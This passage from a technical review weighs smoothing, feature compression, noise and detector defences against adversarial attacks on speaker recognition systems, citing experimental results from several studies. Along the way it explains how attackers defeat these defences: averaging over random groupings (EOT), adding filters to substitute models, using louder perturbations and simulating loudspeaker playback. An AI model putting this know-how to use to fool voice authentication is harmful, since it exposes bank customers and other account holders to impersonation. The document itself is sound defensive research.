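Attackers can also offset the extra queries by starting from a speaker of the same gender as the target or by using a louder perturbation. Without a filter, open-set attacks on the i-vector system took an average of 140 iterations when the original and target speakers were of different genders and 32 when they were of the same gender. On the GMM system, the averages were 45 and 31. In closed-set identification, raising ε from 0.002 to 0.005 cut the average from 124 iterations to 44 on the i-vector system and from 40 to 19 on the GMM system, while the signal-to-noise ratio dropped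 from about 30 decibels to 22.

The 750,000 queries for the recordings that are hardest to attack matter only to an attacker who insists on using one of them. Other attackers can give up after 250 iterations and start again with a different recording.

Hiding the scores is a bigger obstacle for FakeBob, which can't estimate a gradient without them. Microsoft's Azure service returned only a decision and one of three confidence levels, so Chen and colleagues couldn't run their attack on it directly. But some query-based attacks work without scores. Kenansville needs only the decision, and Zheng and colleagues used Occam successfully against Azure's speaker identification.

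Asking the caller to read out a random sentence would probably hinder an attacker more than smoothing would. As Chen and colleagues note, the attacker then has to get past speech recognition as well as speaker recognition, and can't prepare a recording in advance unless the set of sentences is small.

### Transfer attacks

Query limits don't help against transfer attacks, because the attacker crafts the adversarial recording without querying the real system. The attacker builds a substitute system from any available recordings of the target speaker, crafts the adversarial recording on it and then submits the result to the real system.

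Chen and colleagues crafted FakeBob recordings on a GMM system and tested them on nine others, eight based on i-vectors and one on x-vectors. These systems accepted between 34% and 68% of the recordings as the target speaker. Recordings crafted on an i-vector system succeeded every time on five others that differed from it in one setting, such as the frame length or the type of acoustic feature, but the GMM system accepted only 5% of them.

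On Azure's open-set service, 26% of the recordings crafted on the GMM system succeeded, and 34% succeeded when ε was doubled to 0.1. Azure's verification service rejected 190 of 200 recordings as too noisy and accepted only one of the other ten. Transfer attacks of this kind add loud noise. Most of these used ε = 0.05, and the recordings for Azure's open-set service had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 6.8 decibels.

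Newer methods transfer better. *Impact of Speech Length and Phoneme Diversity on PT-AE Attack Success* reports average success rates of 11.3% for FakeBob, 40.0% for QFA2SR and 60.2% for PT-AE in attacks between speakers of the same gender.

None of these transfer tests included a smoothing filter. A recording that still works after a change of model or acoustic features might well survive a short filter too. Chen and colleagues used κ = 3 or more for open-set transfer, and in their non-adaptive test the median filter had failed against much quieter high-confidence recordings. But in the 2025 study of removability, a median filter weakened recordings that had transferred to a second model, so smoothing may stop some of the weaker transfers.

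An attacker who suspects a filter can also put one into the substitute system. This requires no queries or knowledge of the exact kernel size. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of PGD that works through several models in turn until one recording fools them all. An attacker could use the same method on copies of one model with different filters, though that would probably require a louder perturbation.

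### Attacks through a loudspeaker

If the attacker has to play the recording aloud, the sound passes through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone before it reaches the filter. Writing o for everything that happens on the way, the system's score is

S(g(o(x + δ))).

The attacker now faces two transformations instead of one, and o is harder to handle because it depends on the equipment, the room and the background noise, whereas the filter does the same thing every time. Wang and colleagues explain that noise, echoes and the loss of signal in the air can damage a perturbation the attacker computed beforehand.

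Attackers have two ways of coping. One is to use a stronger perturbation, as Chen and colleagues did with FakeBob by raising both ε and κ. With speech at 65 decibels and white noise at 60, 57% of their attacks on an i-vector system still worked, and the system also rejected 30% of genuine recordings. At 75 decibels of noise, only 2% of attacks succeeded, but the system was unusable because it rejected 97% of genuine recordings.

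The other way is to include o in the attack, just as an adaptive attacker includes g. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the replay process and optimised the perturbation through it. This raised the success rate by 17.8 percentage points on average, and at least 33.5% of the attacks worked after real playback. An attacker with such a simulator can easily add a smoothing filter to the end of it.

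How well smoothing works against these attacks on speaker recognition remains unclear. Chen and colleagues ran their loudspeaker tests without a filter. The 2022 study left the question to future work, but suggests that filters could serve as a backup for liveness detection, which tries to tell a human voice from a loudspeaker. The closest evidence comes from speech recognition, where Zheng and colleagues found that their loudspeaker attack, NI-Occam, was more robust to smoothing than Occam. NI-Occam was non-adaptive and hid real command speech in other audio, so the result may not carry over to speaker recognition.

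Playback could make smoothing either more or less effective. It may leave a recording closer to the threshold, where a small further disturbance is enough to stop the attack. But it also tends to weaken the fine, fast-varying detail that a mean filter removes best, so smoothing may have little effect on what remains.

Wang and colleagues released a collection that would allow a direct test. It contains 628,000 samples, covers eight verification models and includes playback through three loudspeakers into three recording devices. However, their basic PGD attack stops once the score passes the threshold. Testing only on samples from that attack would probably make smoothing look better than it is, for the same reason that FakeBob at κ = 0 did.

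## Smoothing acoustic features instead of the waveform

A defender can also smooth the acoustic features after the system has computed them. Feature compression (FeCo) has the strongest published result for this approach, but randomness probably contributes more to its success than smoothing does.

### Neighbours in time and frequency

Acoustic features form a matrix with one row per frame and one column per feature, so each value has neighbours across both frames and features. A filter can combine the same feature from consecutive frames, neighbouring features from the same frame, or all the values in a small rectangle of the matrix, as in image smoothing.

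A filter with the same number of points spans much more time on acoustic features than on the waveform. Seven waveform samples last about 0.4 milliseconds, while seven typical frames cover 85 milliseconds. Wu and colleagues, in their 2021 work on self-supervised models, give 70 milliseconds as a typical length for a single speech sound, so a seven-frame filter can blur one sound into the next.

Smoothing across features makes sense only for some features. In a spectrogram or filter-bank values, neighbouring columns represent neighbouring frequencies, which often have similar energy. Each MFCC column describes a different aspect of the spectrum's shape, so averaging the fifth coefficient with the sixth mixes two unrelated quantities.

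Normalisation also no longer cancels the filter. Let a(t) be a feature in frame t and p(t) the change that the perturbation causes in it. A mean filter along time replaces both with their local averages, a′(t) and p′(t). Subtracting the average over the recording, written ā and p̄, then gives approximately

[a′(t) − ā] + [p′(t) − p̄].

A mean filter applied to the waveform adds roughly the same constant to a feature in every frame, and mean normalisation then subtracts it. When the filter is applied to the features instead, it changes each frame differently, so normalisation does not cancel its effect. Normalisation removes the part of the adversarial perturbation p that is constant throughout the recording, and the filter weakens the part that changes from frame to frame. Neither removes much of a perturbation that drifts over about half a second.

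Chen and colleagues argued in 2022 against simply applying the waveform filters to the features, because a perturbation that is small in the waveform may be large in the features. However, a linear filter such as the mean removes the same proportion of a perturbation when it is scaled up. The overlap between consecutive frames, which is more than half, may matter more, because a perturbation in the audio is likely to affect neighbouring frames in similar ways, making it harder to average out.

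Some experiments avoid this difficulty by letting the attacker change the features directly. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), for example, adds the perturbation to the feature matrix and limits the change to each value. The attacker can then raise a value in one frame and lower it in the next, even if no recording would produce that pattern. Smoothing removes such rapid changes well, so these experiments may overstate how well it would work against real audio.

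### Filters in front of a fake-speech detector

In *Defense against adversarial attacks on spoofing countermeasures of ASV*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested median, mean and Gaussian filters on a spoofing countermeasure, which works alongside a speaker recognition system and decides whether speech is genuine or fake, whoever the speaker is. They didn't test the filters on speaker recognition itself.

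The experiments used two neural networks. One was adapted from VGG, an image recognition network. The other was SENet, from a system that came third for replayed speech and 14th for synthetic and converted speech in the ASVspoof 2019 challenge. Both took a spectrogram of 600 frames by 257 frequencies as input and learned to recognise synthetic and converted speech. The attack was PGD with ten steps. Each step changed a value by up to 0.5, and the total change to each value was limited to 5.

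The table gives the detectors' accuracy. The attacker had full access to the networks but did not know about the filters.

| Test recordings | SENet | VGG | SENet, adversarially trained | VGG, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.97% | 99.99% | 99.75% | 99.99% |
| Attacked, no filter | 48.32% | 37.06% | 92.40% | 98.60% |
| Attacked, median | 82.00% | 92.72% | 93.74% | 98.96% |
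| Attacked, mean | 82.39% | 93.95% | 93.76% | 99.24% |
| Attacked, Gaussian | 78.93% | 84.39% | 83.72% | 87.22% |

The mean filter did as well as the median here, whereas on the waveform it was useless against most versions of PGD. That would make sense if the filters acted on the spectrogram, where a mean filter averages the perturbation after the logarithm rather than before it. The paper describes the attack as a change to the network's input and the filter as a window moving over a picture, which suggests that the filters acted on the spectrogram. However, *The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2023), an overview with the same lead author, describes local smoothing as filtering the waveform and cites the 2020 study as an example.

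The attack was also weak. The detector chooses between two answers, so a fully successful attack would bring accuracy close to 0%, but SENet still got nearly half of the recordings right. One reason may be that the printed algorithm keeps a step only if it brings the attack closer to its goal, whereas PGD normally continues after a bad step. The algorithm has no random element, so after rejecting one step it would keep trying and rejecting the same step.

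Adversarial training alone gave higher accuracy than any filter alone. Adding the median or mean filter raised accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, while adding the Gaussian filter lowered it by 9 to 11 points. The Gaussian filter probably damages the spectrogram, because accuracy with it stayed below 88% even in networks trained to resist the attack. The study does not report accuracy on filtered but unattacked speech, which would show whether this explanation is right.

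Lan and colleagues criticise the study for ignoring adaptive attacks, a serious gap because an attacker can compute gradients through these filters as easily as through a waveform filter. Their account of the study needs some care, though. They describe the filters as being used for speaker verification, and in their comparison table they pair SENet's accuracy under attack (48.32%) with VGG's accuracy after mean filtering (93.95%).

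### The same filters in front of a speaker recogniser

The 2021 study by Wu and colleagues is a more direct test because it placed the three filters in front of a speaker verification system, a ResNet. The attack was five steps of the basic iterative method on 1,000 VoxCeleb1 trials, and again the attacker didn't know about the filters. The filters appear to have acted on the system's MFCC features.

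| Equal error rate | No filter | Gaussian | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 8.87% | 30.30% | 27.06% | 27.71% |
| Attacked speech | 66.02% | 31.60% | 29.65% | 29.44% |

The filters removed nearly all of the attack's effect. With filtering, the equal error rate was at most 2.6 percentage points higher on attacked speech than on ordinary speech. But the filtered system was wrong more than a quarter of the time even on ordinary speech, which is too often for practical use.

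Smoothing the features damages ordinary speech far more than smoothing the waveform does. When Wu and colleagues smoothed the waveform in front of a similar network in their voting study, the mean filter didn't increase false rejections. The two tests used different error measures and trials, but we would expect this contrast from the normalisation argument, because a mean filter that normalisation can't cancel affects both the attack and the speaker's voice. Smoothing across unrelated MFCC coefficients may have added to the damage, although the paper doesn't give the shape of the window.

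### How feature compression works

Chen and colleagues designed FeCo for their 2022 study as an alternative to moving waveform filters to the features. It shortens the feature matrix by grouping similar frames and averaging each group:

1. Take a matrix of N frames and choose a cluster ratio r between 0 and 1.
2. Set the number of groups to K = N × r, rounded up.
3. Sort the N frames into K groups with a clustering algorithm.
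4. Replace each group with the average of its frames.
5. Pass the K averages to the rest of the system as a new, shorter matrix.

A four-second recording has about 400 frames. With r = 0.2, FeCo turns them into 80, each the average of five frames on average.

Chen and colleagues used two clustering algorithms. Ordinary k-means picks K frames at random as starting centres, assigns every frame to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, then repeats the last two steps. It ignores when each frame occurred. Warped k-means adds constraints that preserve the order of the frames, so each group is a run of consecutive frames.

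For example, suppose a recording has six frames with one feature each, and the feature values are 1, 2, 9, 10, 1 and 2. If r = 0.5, there are three groups.

| Method | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter, k = 3 | overlapping windows of three frames | 4, 7, 6.7, 4.3 |
| Warped k-means | (1, 2), (9, 10), (1, 2) | 1.5, 9.5, 1.5 |
| Ordinary k-means | (1, 1), (2, 2), (9, 10) | 1, 2, 9.5, in any order |

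Warped k-means is close to local smoothing, since it averages neighbouring frames. Unlike a mean filter, it uses non-overlapping windows whose boundaries follow changes in the sound, so it doesn't blur the jump from 2 to 9. Ordinary k-means is closer to the non-local smoothing that Xu and colleagues described for images. It averages the first frame with the fifth because they are alike, and in real speech it could merge two instances of the same vowel several seconds apart. The 2023 overview by Wu and colleagues lists FeCo under lossy pre-processing, with quantisation and speech compression, rather than under local smoothing.

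### Feature compression against attacks made without knowledge of it

Chen and colleagues tested FeCo at four points in their i-vector system: on the original MFCC features, after adding their rates of change, after normalisation, and after removing frames without speech. It worked best on the original features. The table compares the accuracy of these four versions with that of a median filter applied to the waveform.

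| Attack | Median on waveform, k = 7 | FeCo, ordinary k-means, r = 0.2 | FeCo, warped k-means, r = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 77.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| SirenAttack | 70.6% | 92.1% | 91.7% |
| FakeBob | 71.5% | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| FGSM | 65.6% | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Kenansville | 41.8% | 26.7% | 24.0% |
| PGD, 10 to 100 steps | 17.1% to 24.5% | 12.7% to 20.8% | 3.5% to 6.5% |

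Both versions harm ordinary speech far less than the median filter does, and they stop more of the attacks that end close to the decision boundary. Ordinary k-means is also more accurate against Carlini-Wagner at κ = 50, at 42.0% compared with 26.9% for the median filter. Neither version beats the median filter against PGD.

Warped k-means, the version closest to local smoothing, did worst against PGD, but the loss of locality may not explain the difference. The two versions used different cluster ratios, and warped k-means averaged only about three frames at a time. At the three later points, where both algorithms used r = 0.1, warped k-means did slightly better against PGD, though accuracy never exceeded 3.5% with either.

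Chen and colleagues suggest that FeCo works best on the original features because changes made early carry over to everything computed later. Part of the reason may be the rates of change, which measure how fast the sound changes and make up two-thirds of the system's 72 numbers per frame. Ordinary k-means returns the averaged frames in no particular order, so the system calculates these rates from frames that were never next to each other. This could disrupt the attack as well as some genuine speech. When ordinary k-means was applied after the rates had been calculated, accuracy on ordinary speech rose to 99.4%, but accuracy against PGD was never above 1.1%. Averaging ten frames into one at that stage barely weakened the attack, though it didn't make speakers harder to recognise.

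### Attacks that take feature compression into account

FeCo groups the frames differently each time because k-means starts from randomly chosen frames. A perturbation that works with one grouping may fail with another. A white-box attacker can get around this by running the model on the same recording many times, averaging the loss over the different groupings and following the gradient of that average. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

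Chen and colleagues also devised an attack against FeCo. It takes a recording that fools the undefended system and repeats every frame about 1/r times, so that FeCo will merge the copies and restore the original frames. FeCo recovered nearly the same frames but in a different order, and the attack was less effective than EOT. The attack is also easier to hear, because the attacker has to turn the repeated frames back into audio.

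White-box attackers could get past FeCo on the i-vector system by using EOT or a higher κ. FakeBob, SirenAttack and Kenansville remained limited even when they queried the system with FeCo in place, which is an advantage over a fixed waveform filter. FakeBob estimates the gradient from the system's scores, and with FeCo those scores also vary with the grouping. Chen and colleagues suggest that NATTACK, which has broken randomised defences for images, might do better, but they didn't test it.

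Adaptive hidden voice attacks succeeded against FeCo in 53.8% of cases with reversed windows and 67.4% with sped-up speech, the lowest rates for any of the study's 22 defences. Adaptive cloned speech still succeeded 79.1% of the time.

### Feature compression with adversarial training

FeCo worked best when combined with adversarial training. Chen and colleagues couldn't train the i-vector system this way because it is trained without labels, so they switched to AudioNet, which they trained to tell 251 speakers apart. They built FeCo into the network and trained it on adversarial examples made with ten-step PGD, averaging over ten random groupings. All the attacks in the table account for the defence.

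| Accuracy | Adversarial training alone | Adversarial training with FeCo |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 95.67% | 97.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 58.19% | 93.65% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 53.83% | 85.50% |
| FakeBob | 85.63% | 98.08% |
| Kenansville | 0.03% | 39.94% |
| PGD, 100 steps, tuned | 47.0% | 60.62% |

The last row is the best guide to FeCo's strength, because the attack in the rows above it averaged over only 50 groupings, which turned out to be too few. Chen and colleagues then used 1,000 of the test recordings and varied the number of groupings, the number of steps and the step size until the attack stopped improving. FeCo's lead over adversarial training alone fell from about 32 percentage points against 100-step PGD to 13.62 against the strengthened attack. With both defences combined, the attack still succeeded on more than a third of the recordings.

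The tuned attack averaged over 275 groupings at each of 100 steps, so it queried the model 27,500 times per recording. Without FeCo, 100 queries were enough. Unlike FakeBob's queries, these can run on a copy of the model, because the attack is white-box. A bank therefore can't stop them by limiting login attempts, and the attacker only needs more computing time.

Attackers can also get past the defence more often if they accept a louder perturbation. With κ = 25, the Carlini-Wagner attack beat the combined defence almost every time, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.6 decibels. At that ratio, the speech has only about six times the amplitude of the perturbation, so a listener would probably notice it.

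### Averaging or randomness

Chen and colleagues credit the improvement to FeCo's randomness. Because the grouping changes each time, the network trains on many versions of the same recording, much as image classifiers benefit from randomly cropped or altered pictures. They also compared FeCo with added noise, another random defence. Attacks on the noise defence stopped improving after averaging over about 50 random draws, compared with 275 for FeCo. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that FeCo is more random.

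If they are right, the result is only weak evidence for smoothing itself. A median or mean filter always gives the same output for the same input, so it adds no variety to training and gives the attacker no randomness to average over. In the same experiment, adding either waveform filter to adversarial training gave a worse overall score than adversarial training alone.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of randomness, however, because FeCo also averages frames and shortens the recording, and either could help without it. A fair comparison would train one network with random groupings and another with groupings fixed for each recording. Chen and colleagues didn't run this comparison. They also didn't combine adversarial training with warped k-means, the version of FeCo closest to local smoothing.

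No other research group seems to have tested FeCo or published an attack designed to defeat it. *QFA2SR* (2023), a transfer attack from the group that developed FeCo, was tested against seven waveform defences from the 2022 study, including the mean and median filters, but not against FeCo. Those seven defences worked by lowering the scores of attacked recordings, but they also lowered the scores of ordinary speech.

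## Smoothing combined with adversarial training or used as a detector

A defender can put a smoothing filter in front of a model trained on adversarial examples, but in the best-documented test of this combination, the filters made the model less accurate against strong attacks. A defender can also use smoothing to detect attacks, by flagging recordings whose scores change by a suspicious amount when smoothed. This use looks more promising, but few researchers have tested it, and an attacker who knows about it can probably defeat it.

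### Training a network behind a filter

Adversarial training looks for the model weights w that minimise the average, over all training recordings, of

max L(w, x + δ, y), with |δ(i)| ≤ ε for every sample i.

The loss L grows as the model's prediction moves away from the correct speaker y, so the maximum is the loss under the most damaging perturbation within the bound. It cannot be computed exactly, so Chen et al. (2022) approximated it with ten steps of PGD. They built the smoothing filter g into AudioNet as a fixed layer, which replaces x + δ with g(x + δ). The network then learned from filtered speech and from attacks computed with the filter in place.

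Each version of AudioNet was trained on 25,652 recordings of 251 speakers and tested on 2,887 other recordings. Without adversarial training, AudioNet recognised 99.06% of ordinary recordings and none of those attacked with PGD. The table gives the accuracy of three adversarially trained versions under attacks that were all designed to take the filter into account.

| Attack | No filter | Mean filter | Median filter |
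|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.67% | 93.59% | 92.76% |
| FGSM | 75.20% | 82.72% | 65.85% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 58.19% | 53.83% | 49.77% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 53.83% | 43.12% | 44.13% |
| CW∞, 100 steps | 55.56% | 45.24% | 46.66% |
| FakeBob | 85.63% | 83.55% | 76.38% |
| SirenAttack | 86.73% | 87.08% | 77.24% |
| Kenansville | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.17% |

Against 100 steps of PGD, either filter lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points. The mean filter clearly helps only against FGSM, where it adds 7.5 points, and this gain is gone by the tenth step of PGD. An attacker who can run FGSM can also run PGD, so the gain has little practical value. The median filter lowers accuracy against every attack except Kenansville, which succeeds almost every time with either filter or none. Chen and colleagues also added recordings altered by Kenansville to the training data, but this didn't help against the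 attack and made the network much worse on ordinary speech.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed bound on the size of its perturbation, reduced accuracy to 0% with or without a filter. Adversarial training forced it to use a louder perturbation, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 55.9 to 37.0 decibels. The mean filter lowered the ratio by a further 1.5 decibels, while the median filter raised it by 0.9, making the perturbation slightly quieter.

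Median and mean filters did slightly help the adversarially trained fake-speech detectors in the previous section, but those attackers didn't know about the filters.

### Why a filter might weaken a trained network

Chen and colleagues do not explain the drop, beyond noting that researchers have seen the same thing with images. They credit FeCo's success to randomness, which a fixed filter lacks. That would explain why the filters did not help, but not why they did harm.

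The filter may remove some of what distinguishes one speaker from another, so that a smaller perturbation is enough to make the system mistake one for the other. The lower accuracy on ordinary speech fits this explanation. Down-sampling, another fixed layer in the same experiment, fits it less well, because it lowered accuracy by only 0.35 points on ordinary speech but by nearly ten points against 100-step PGD.

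The filter may also make adversarial training less effective. If ten steps of PGD find weaker perturbations through a filter, the network trains on weaker attacks, and a longer attack can then find perturbations it didn't learn to resist. Increasing the attack from 10 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by 4.4 points without a filter and by 10.7 points with the mean filter, which is consistent with this explanation. The drop was only 5.6 points with the median filter, so the explanation may not apply to both filters.

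Fixed filters can disrupt training. With a low-pass filter as the layer, the network reached only 24% accuracy on its training recordings and 2% on the test recordings. This is odd, because down-sampling removes much the same frequencies, and the network trained with down-sampling learned normally. How a filter is built may therefore matter a good deal. Chen and colleagues don't mention choosing new kernel sizes for AudioNet, so they presumably kept k = 17 and k = 7 from the i-vector system. A shorter window might do less harm.

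### Detecting an attack by the change in score

Xu and colleagues proposed filters for images mainly as detectors, and the same idea carries over to voices. The system scores the recording as it arrived, giving s, and again after smoothing, giving s′. It raises an alarm if

|s − s′| > τ.

An attacker tunes the perturbation precisely, so light smoothing should change the score of an adversarial recording a lot, while an ordinary voice should score about the same. Chen and colleagues suggested using their filters to detect attacks this way in 2022 but didn't test it.

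When smoothing is used as a detector, the system still bases its decision on the unfiltered recording, so damage to genuine speech matters only when it causes a false alarm. If a filter lowered every genuine speaker's score by the same amount, the defender could set τ just above that amount and raise no false alarms. False alarms come from genuine recordings whose scores change much more than the rest.

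For an invented example, take a system that accepts scores of 0.50 or more.

| Recording | Before smoothing | After smoothing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine A | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Genuine B | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Genuine C | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Genuine D | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Attack E, stops at the threshold | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Attack F, stops at the threshold, similar voice | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
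| Attack G, high confidence | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Attack H, high confidence, barely weakened | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.07 |

With τ = 0.20, the detector raises no false alarms but misses attacks F and H. At τ = 0.10, it catches F but also flags genuine speaker D. At τ = 0.06, it catches all four attacks but flags half the genuine speakers.

A cruder detector ignores the size of the change and raises an alarm only if the decision flips. In the example, it catches E and F, which had no margin, and misses G and H. This detector catches attacks that stop at the decision boundary most easily and high-confidence attacks least easily. The i-vector results support this, since the mean filter undid most of the Carlini-Wagner attacks at κ = 0 but none of the PGD attacks in the main test.

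Measuring the size of the change makes high confidence less of a protection. If the original recording scored D below the threshold and smoothing leaves a fraction r of the attack's effect, the score falls by

(1 − r)(D + κ).

For a given r, this change grows with κ, because the filter has more to remove when an attack has raised the score further. A high-confidence attack such as H avoids detection only if the filter hardly weakens it. The smallest changes may come from attacks like F, which start from a voice close to the victim's and stop as soon as they succeed. A defender can catch these by also checking whether the decision flips, but this causes more false alarms.

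The mean filter's 0% accuracy against PGD therefore doesn't rule it out as a detector. The filter could have halved the wrong speaker's lead in score without ever making the correct speaker score highest. Chen and colleagues don't report the scores after mean filtering, which are needed to check this.

### Smoothing as the only signal

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) came closest to a direct test in *FraudWhistler*, where they compared 15 ways of distorting a recording before choosing some for a detector. They used PGD to attack ECAPA-TDNN with cosine scores, which run from −1 to 1. For each distortion, they measured how much further the score fell for an attacked recording than for an ordinary one. They then repeated the measurement with an adaptive attack, designed to make the recording match the victim both before and after the distortion.

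| Distortion | Gap, non-adaptive attack | Gap, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Quantisation | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Smoothing | 0.43 | −0.20 |
| Down-sampling and restoring | 0.34 | −0.09 |
| High-pass and low-pass filtering | 0.18 | −0.16 |

When the attacker doesn't know about the defence, smoothing changes the scores of attacked recordings substantially more than those of genuine ones, and it adds less than 1% to the running time. Under the adaptive attack, smoothing changes the scores of attacked recordings less than those of genuine ones, so a detector that flags unstable scores would flag genuine speakers first. The defender could also treat unusually stable recordings as suspicious, but an attacker who knew this could aim for an ordinary amount of change.

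Wang and colleagues dropped smoothing from their design because of this result. They don't say which smoothing filter they used or how long its window was. The gap can't be converted into a detection rate without knowing how much scores vary between recordings. No published study appears to report how many attacks on speaker recognition a detector based on local smoothing alone catches at a given false-alarm rate.

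### FraudWhistler

The finished detector uses six other distortions: quantisation, storing the audio at 8 bits per sample, white noise, reverberation, deleting short stretches of sound and deleting bands of frequencies. Quantisation and noise each come in two strengths, which makes eight altered copies of every recording. The detector works in four steps:

1. Score the original recording and all eight copies.
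2. Subtract the original's score from each copy's score.
3. Calculate the variance, range, mean and maximum of these differences, and compare the two strengths of quantisation and of noise.
4. Pass all these numbers to a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns the normal range from genuine recordings alone and flags whatever falls outside it.

Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on 700 genuine trials and no attacks, so it isn't tied to any particular attack. They tested it on 300 other genuine trials and 500 attacks, 100 from each of five methods. The attackers knew the recognition model but not the detector.

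| Task | Attacks detected | Genuine trials passed |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 87.8% | 94.3% |
| Closed-set identification | 86.2% | 94.3% |
| Open-set identification | 94.0% | 92.7% |

The paper's headline figure of 98.7% counts both detected attacks and missed attacks that failed to fool the recogniser anyway. This is a fair measure of the whole system's safety, since a failed attack does no harm, but it isn't a detection rate. Even without a detector, between 17% and 23% of the attacks failed.

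The false alarms look more serious at scale. If ten of the Bank of Ireland's 11,000 daily calls were attacks, a detector with the verification figures above would flag about nine of them and more than 600 genuine callers. The bank would need a second way to check everyone flagged.

FraudWhistler also depends on the recogniser's scores. When Wang and colleagues gave it only the recogniser's decisions, it passed 31% of genuine verification trials. They reported that it added about 2% to the running time, but that figure appears to leave out the time the recogniser needs to score the eight extra copies.

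For the adaptive test, they optimised one perturbation to work on the original recording and through all six distortions. The attack succeeded more often as they raised ε from 0.001 to 0.1. When it succeeded about 75% of the time, the signal-to-noise ratio was below 15 decibels, so the perturbation was easy to hear. They also asked 31 volunteers to pick out attacked recordings. As the perturbation got louder, the listeners became more accurate and the detector became less accurate, and the two were equally accurate at 84%.

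The paper calls this 84% the worst case, on the grounds that a person would notice any louder attack. But no one may be listening on an automated phone line, and the detector's accuracy keeps falling as attacks get louder.

It is also unclear how strong the adaptive attack was. The formula in the main text correctly distorts the attacked recording, but the algorithm in the appendix distorts the original recording and adds the perturbation afterwards, so the perturbation would not be optimised to survive the distortion. This may be a misprint, but if the experiment followed the appendix, a proper adaptive attack could do better.

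### Detectors that rebuild or add noise to the recording

More recent detectors still compare scores but replace the filter with something more elaborate. *MDD* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) hides 10% of the recording's spectrogram and adds noise. A diffusion model, a neural network trained to recover clean speech from noise, then reconstructs the spectrogram with the help of a transcript. *MDD* sets the threshold τ from clean speech alone, as the smallest value that keeps false alarms within a target. On 1,000 recordings attacked with 50 steps of PGD, the detector caught 98.0% with a false-alarm target of 10% and 96.9% with a target of 5%.

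Verification on the rebuilt versions of attacked recordings had an equal error rate of 18.0%, far too high for normal use, so processing that cleans a recording badly can still reveal an attack. But when Bai and colleagues hid the entire spectrogram, detection fell to 55.4%, even at a 10% false-alarm rate. A median filter damages voices but disturbs strong attacks, so it might also work better as a detector than as a defence, though this is untested.

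In their 2026 study, Bai and colleagues lowered the false alarm target to 1%. The best detector, which adds noise shaped by a trained network, caught 96.6% of the recordings attacked with 50 steps of PGD. Plain random noise caught 94.6%, so a more elaborate method can improve on it only slightly, at least against attackers who don't expect the detector. These are high-confidence attacks, so the result also supports measuring the size of the change instead of checking whether the decision flips. Neither study by this group tested its detector against an adaptive attack.

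A detector that relies on scores can also miss attacks built on a different model. Wang and colleagues, in their 2025 work on over-the-air attacks, tested one that resynthesises the recording with a vocoder, a network that turns acoustic features back into sound. It missed 30.0% of the attacks in their collection and flagged 12.1% of genuine recordings. They explain that a perturbation made for one model often barely changes another model's score, so the detector has little to measure. Some of these misses are probably harmless, because a perturbation that doesn't change the score won't get an impostor accepted. The paper doesn't separate the harmless misses from the dangerous ones.

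Their alternative, CODA-OCC, doesn't use scores. It takes features from several layers of wav2vec 2.0, a speech network similar to WavLM, and learns the region that genuine speech occupies. It treats anything too far from the centre of that region as an attack. This cut the rate of missed attacks to 11.2%. The false alarm rate was 11.3% overall, but it was 2.6% for audiobook recordings and 19.9% for the noisier YouTube interviews, even though the training had included steps to make the two kinds of recording look alike to the detector.

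## How smoothing compares with added noise, codecs and generative cleaning

Instead of smoothing a recording, a defender can add random noise to it, compress and decompress it, or have a neural network regenerate it. Each has published results that look better than smoothing's, but many of the best figures come from tests where the attack was not adapted to the defence or was adapted poorly.

### Added noise

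On the i-vector system that Chen and colleagues used in 2022, adding noise worked far better than median or mean filtering against attackers who didn't know about the defence. With added noise, the system recognised between 75.6% and 81.2% of recordings attacked with PGD, compared with at most 24.5% with the median filter and 0% with the mean filter. Accuracy on ordinary speech was 89.2% with added noise, 83.9% with the median filter and 98.1% with the mean filter.

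In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2021) defended a GMM system against FakeBob by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.002, the same size as the perturbation bound. FakeBob's success rate fell from 100% to 5.2%, and the attack took 25 times as long. They also tried a denoiser that estimates the spectrum of white noise and removes it, but this only reduced the success rate to 56%.

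The same team's longer paper, *Defending against FakeBob Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems with Noise-Adding* (2022), reports similar results on an i-vector system, where noise cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 0.5% and denoising cut it to 38.6%. The noise had little effect on genuine speakers. Averaged over five enrolled speakers, the GMM system's equal error rate rose from 6.2% to 7.1%, though it reached 11.6% with noise two and a half times as strong.

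The 5.2% figure overstates the protection. FakeBob's queries went through the noise, so the attack was adaptive, but it stopped the first time a noisy score reached the threshold, probably often because the noise happened to raise the score on that query. The researchers then submitted the resulting recordings 100 times with fresh noise, and the system usually rejected them. But it had already accepted once any recording that reached the threshold during the attack, and an attacker whose queries are real login attempts needs only one acceptance. The slowdown, from an average of 23 iterations to 605, may therefore be a better measure of the protection.

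The 2022 paper also tests attacks it calls adaptive, but the attacker crafts them on the system without noise, so they are non-adaptive in the sense used so far. They succeeded more often than the attack that went through the noise. At ε = 0.002, 33.5% of the recordings succeeded, rising to 49.8% when the attacker aimed for a score 30% above the threshold. At ε = 0.005, 72.7% succeeded without the higher target.

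An attack that accounts for the defence shouldn't do worse than one that ignores it, so the 5.2% probably reflects a weakness in the attack. The team didn't test a stronger version that both sends its queries through the noise and aims for a margin.

### Why randomness matters

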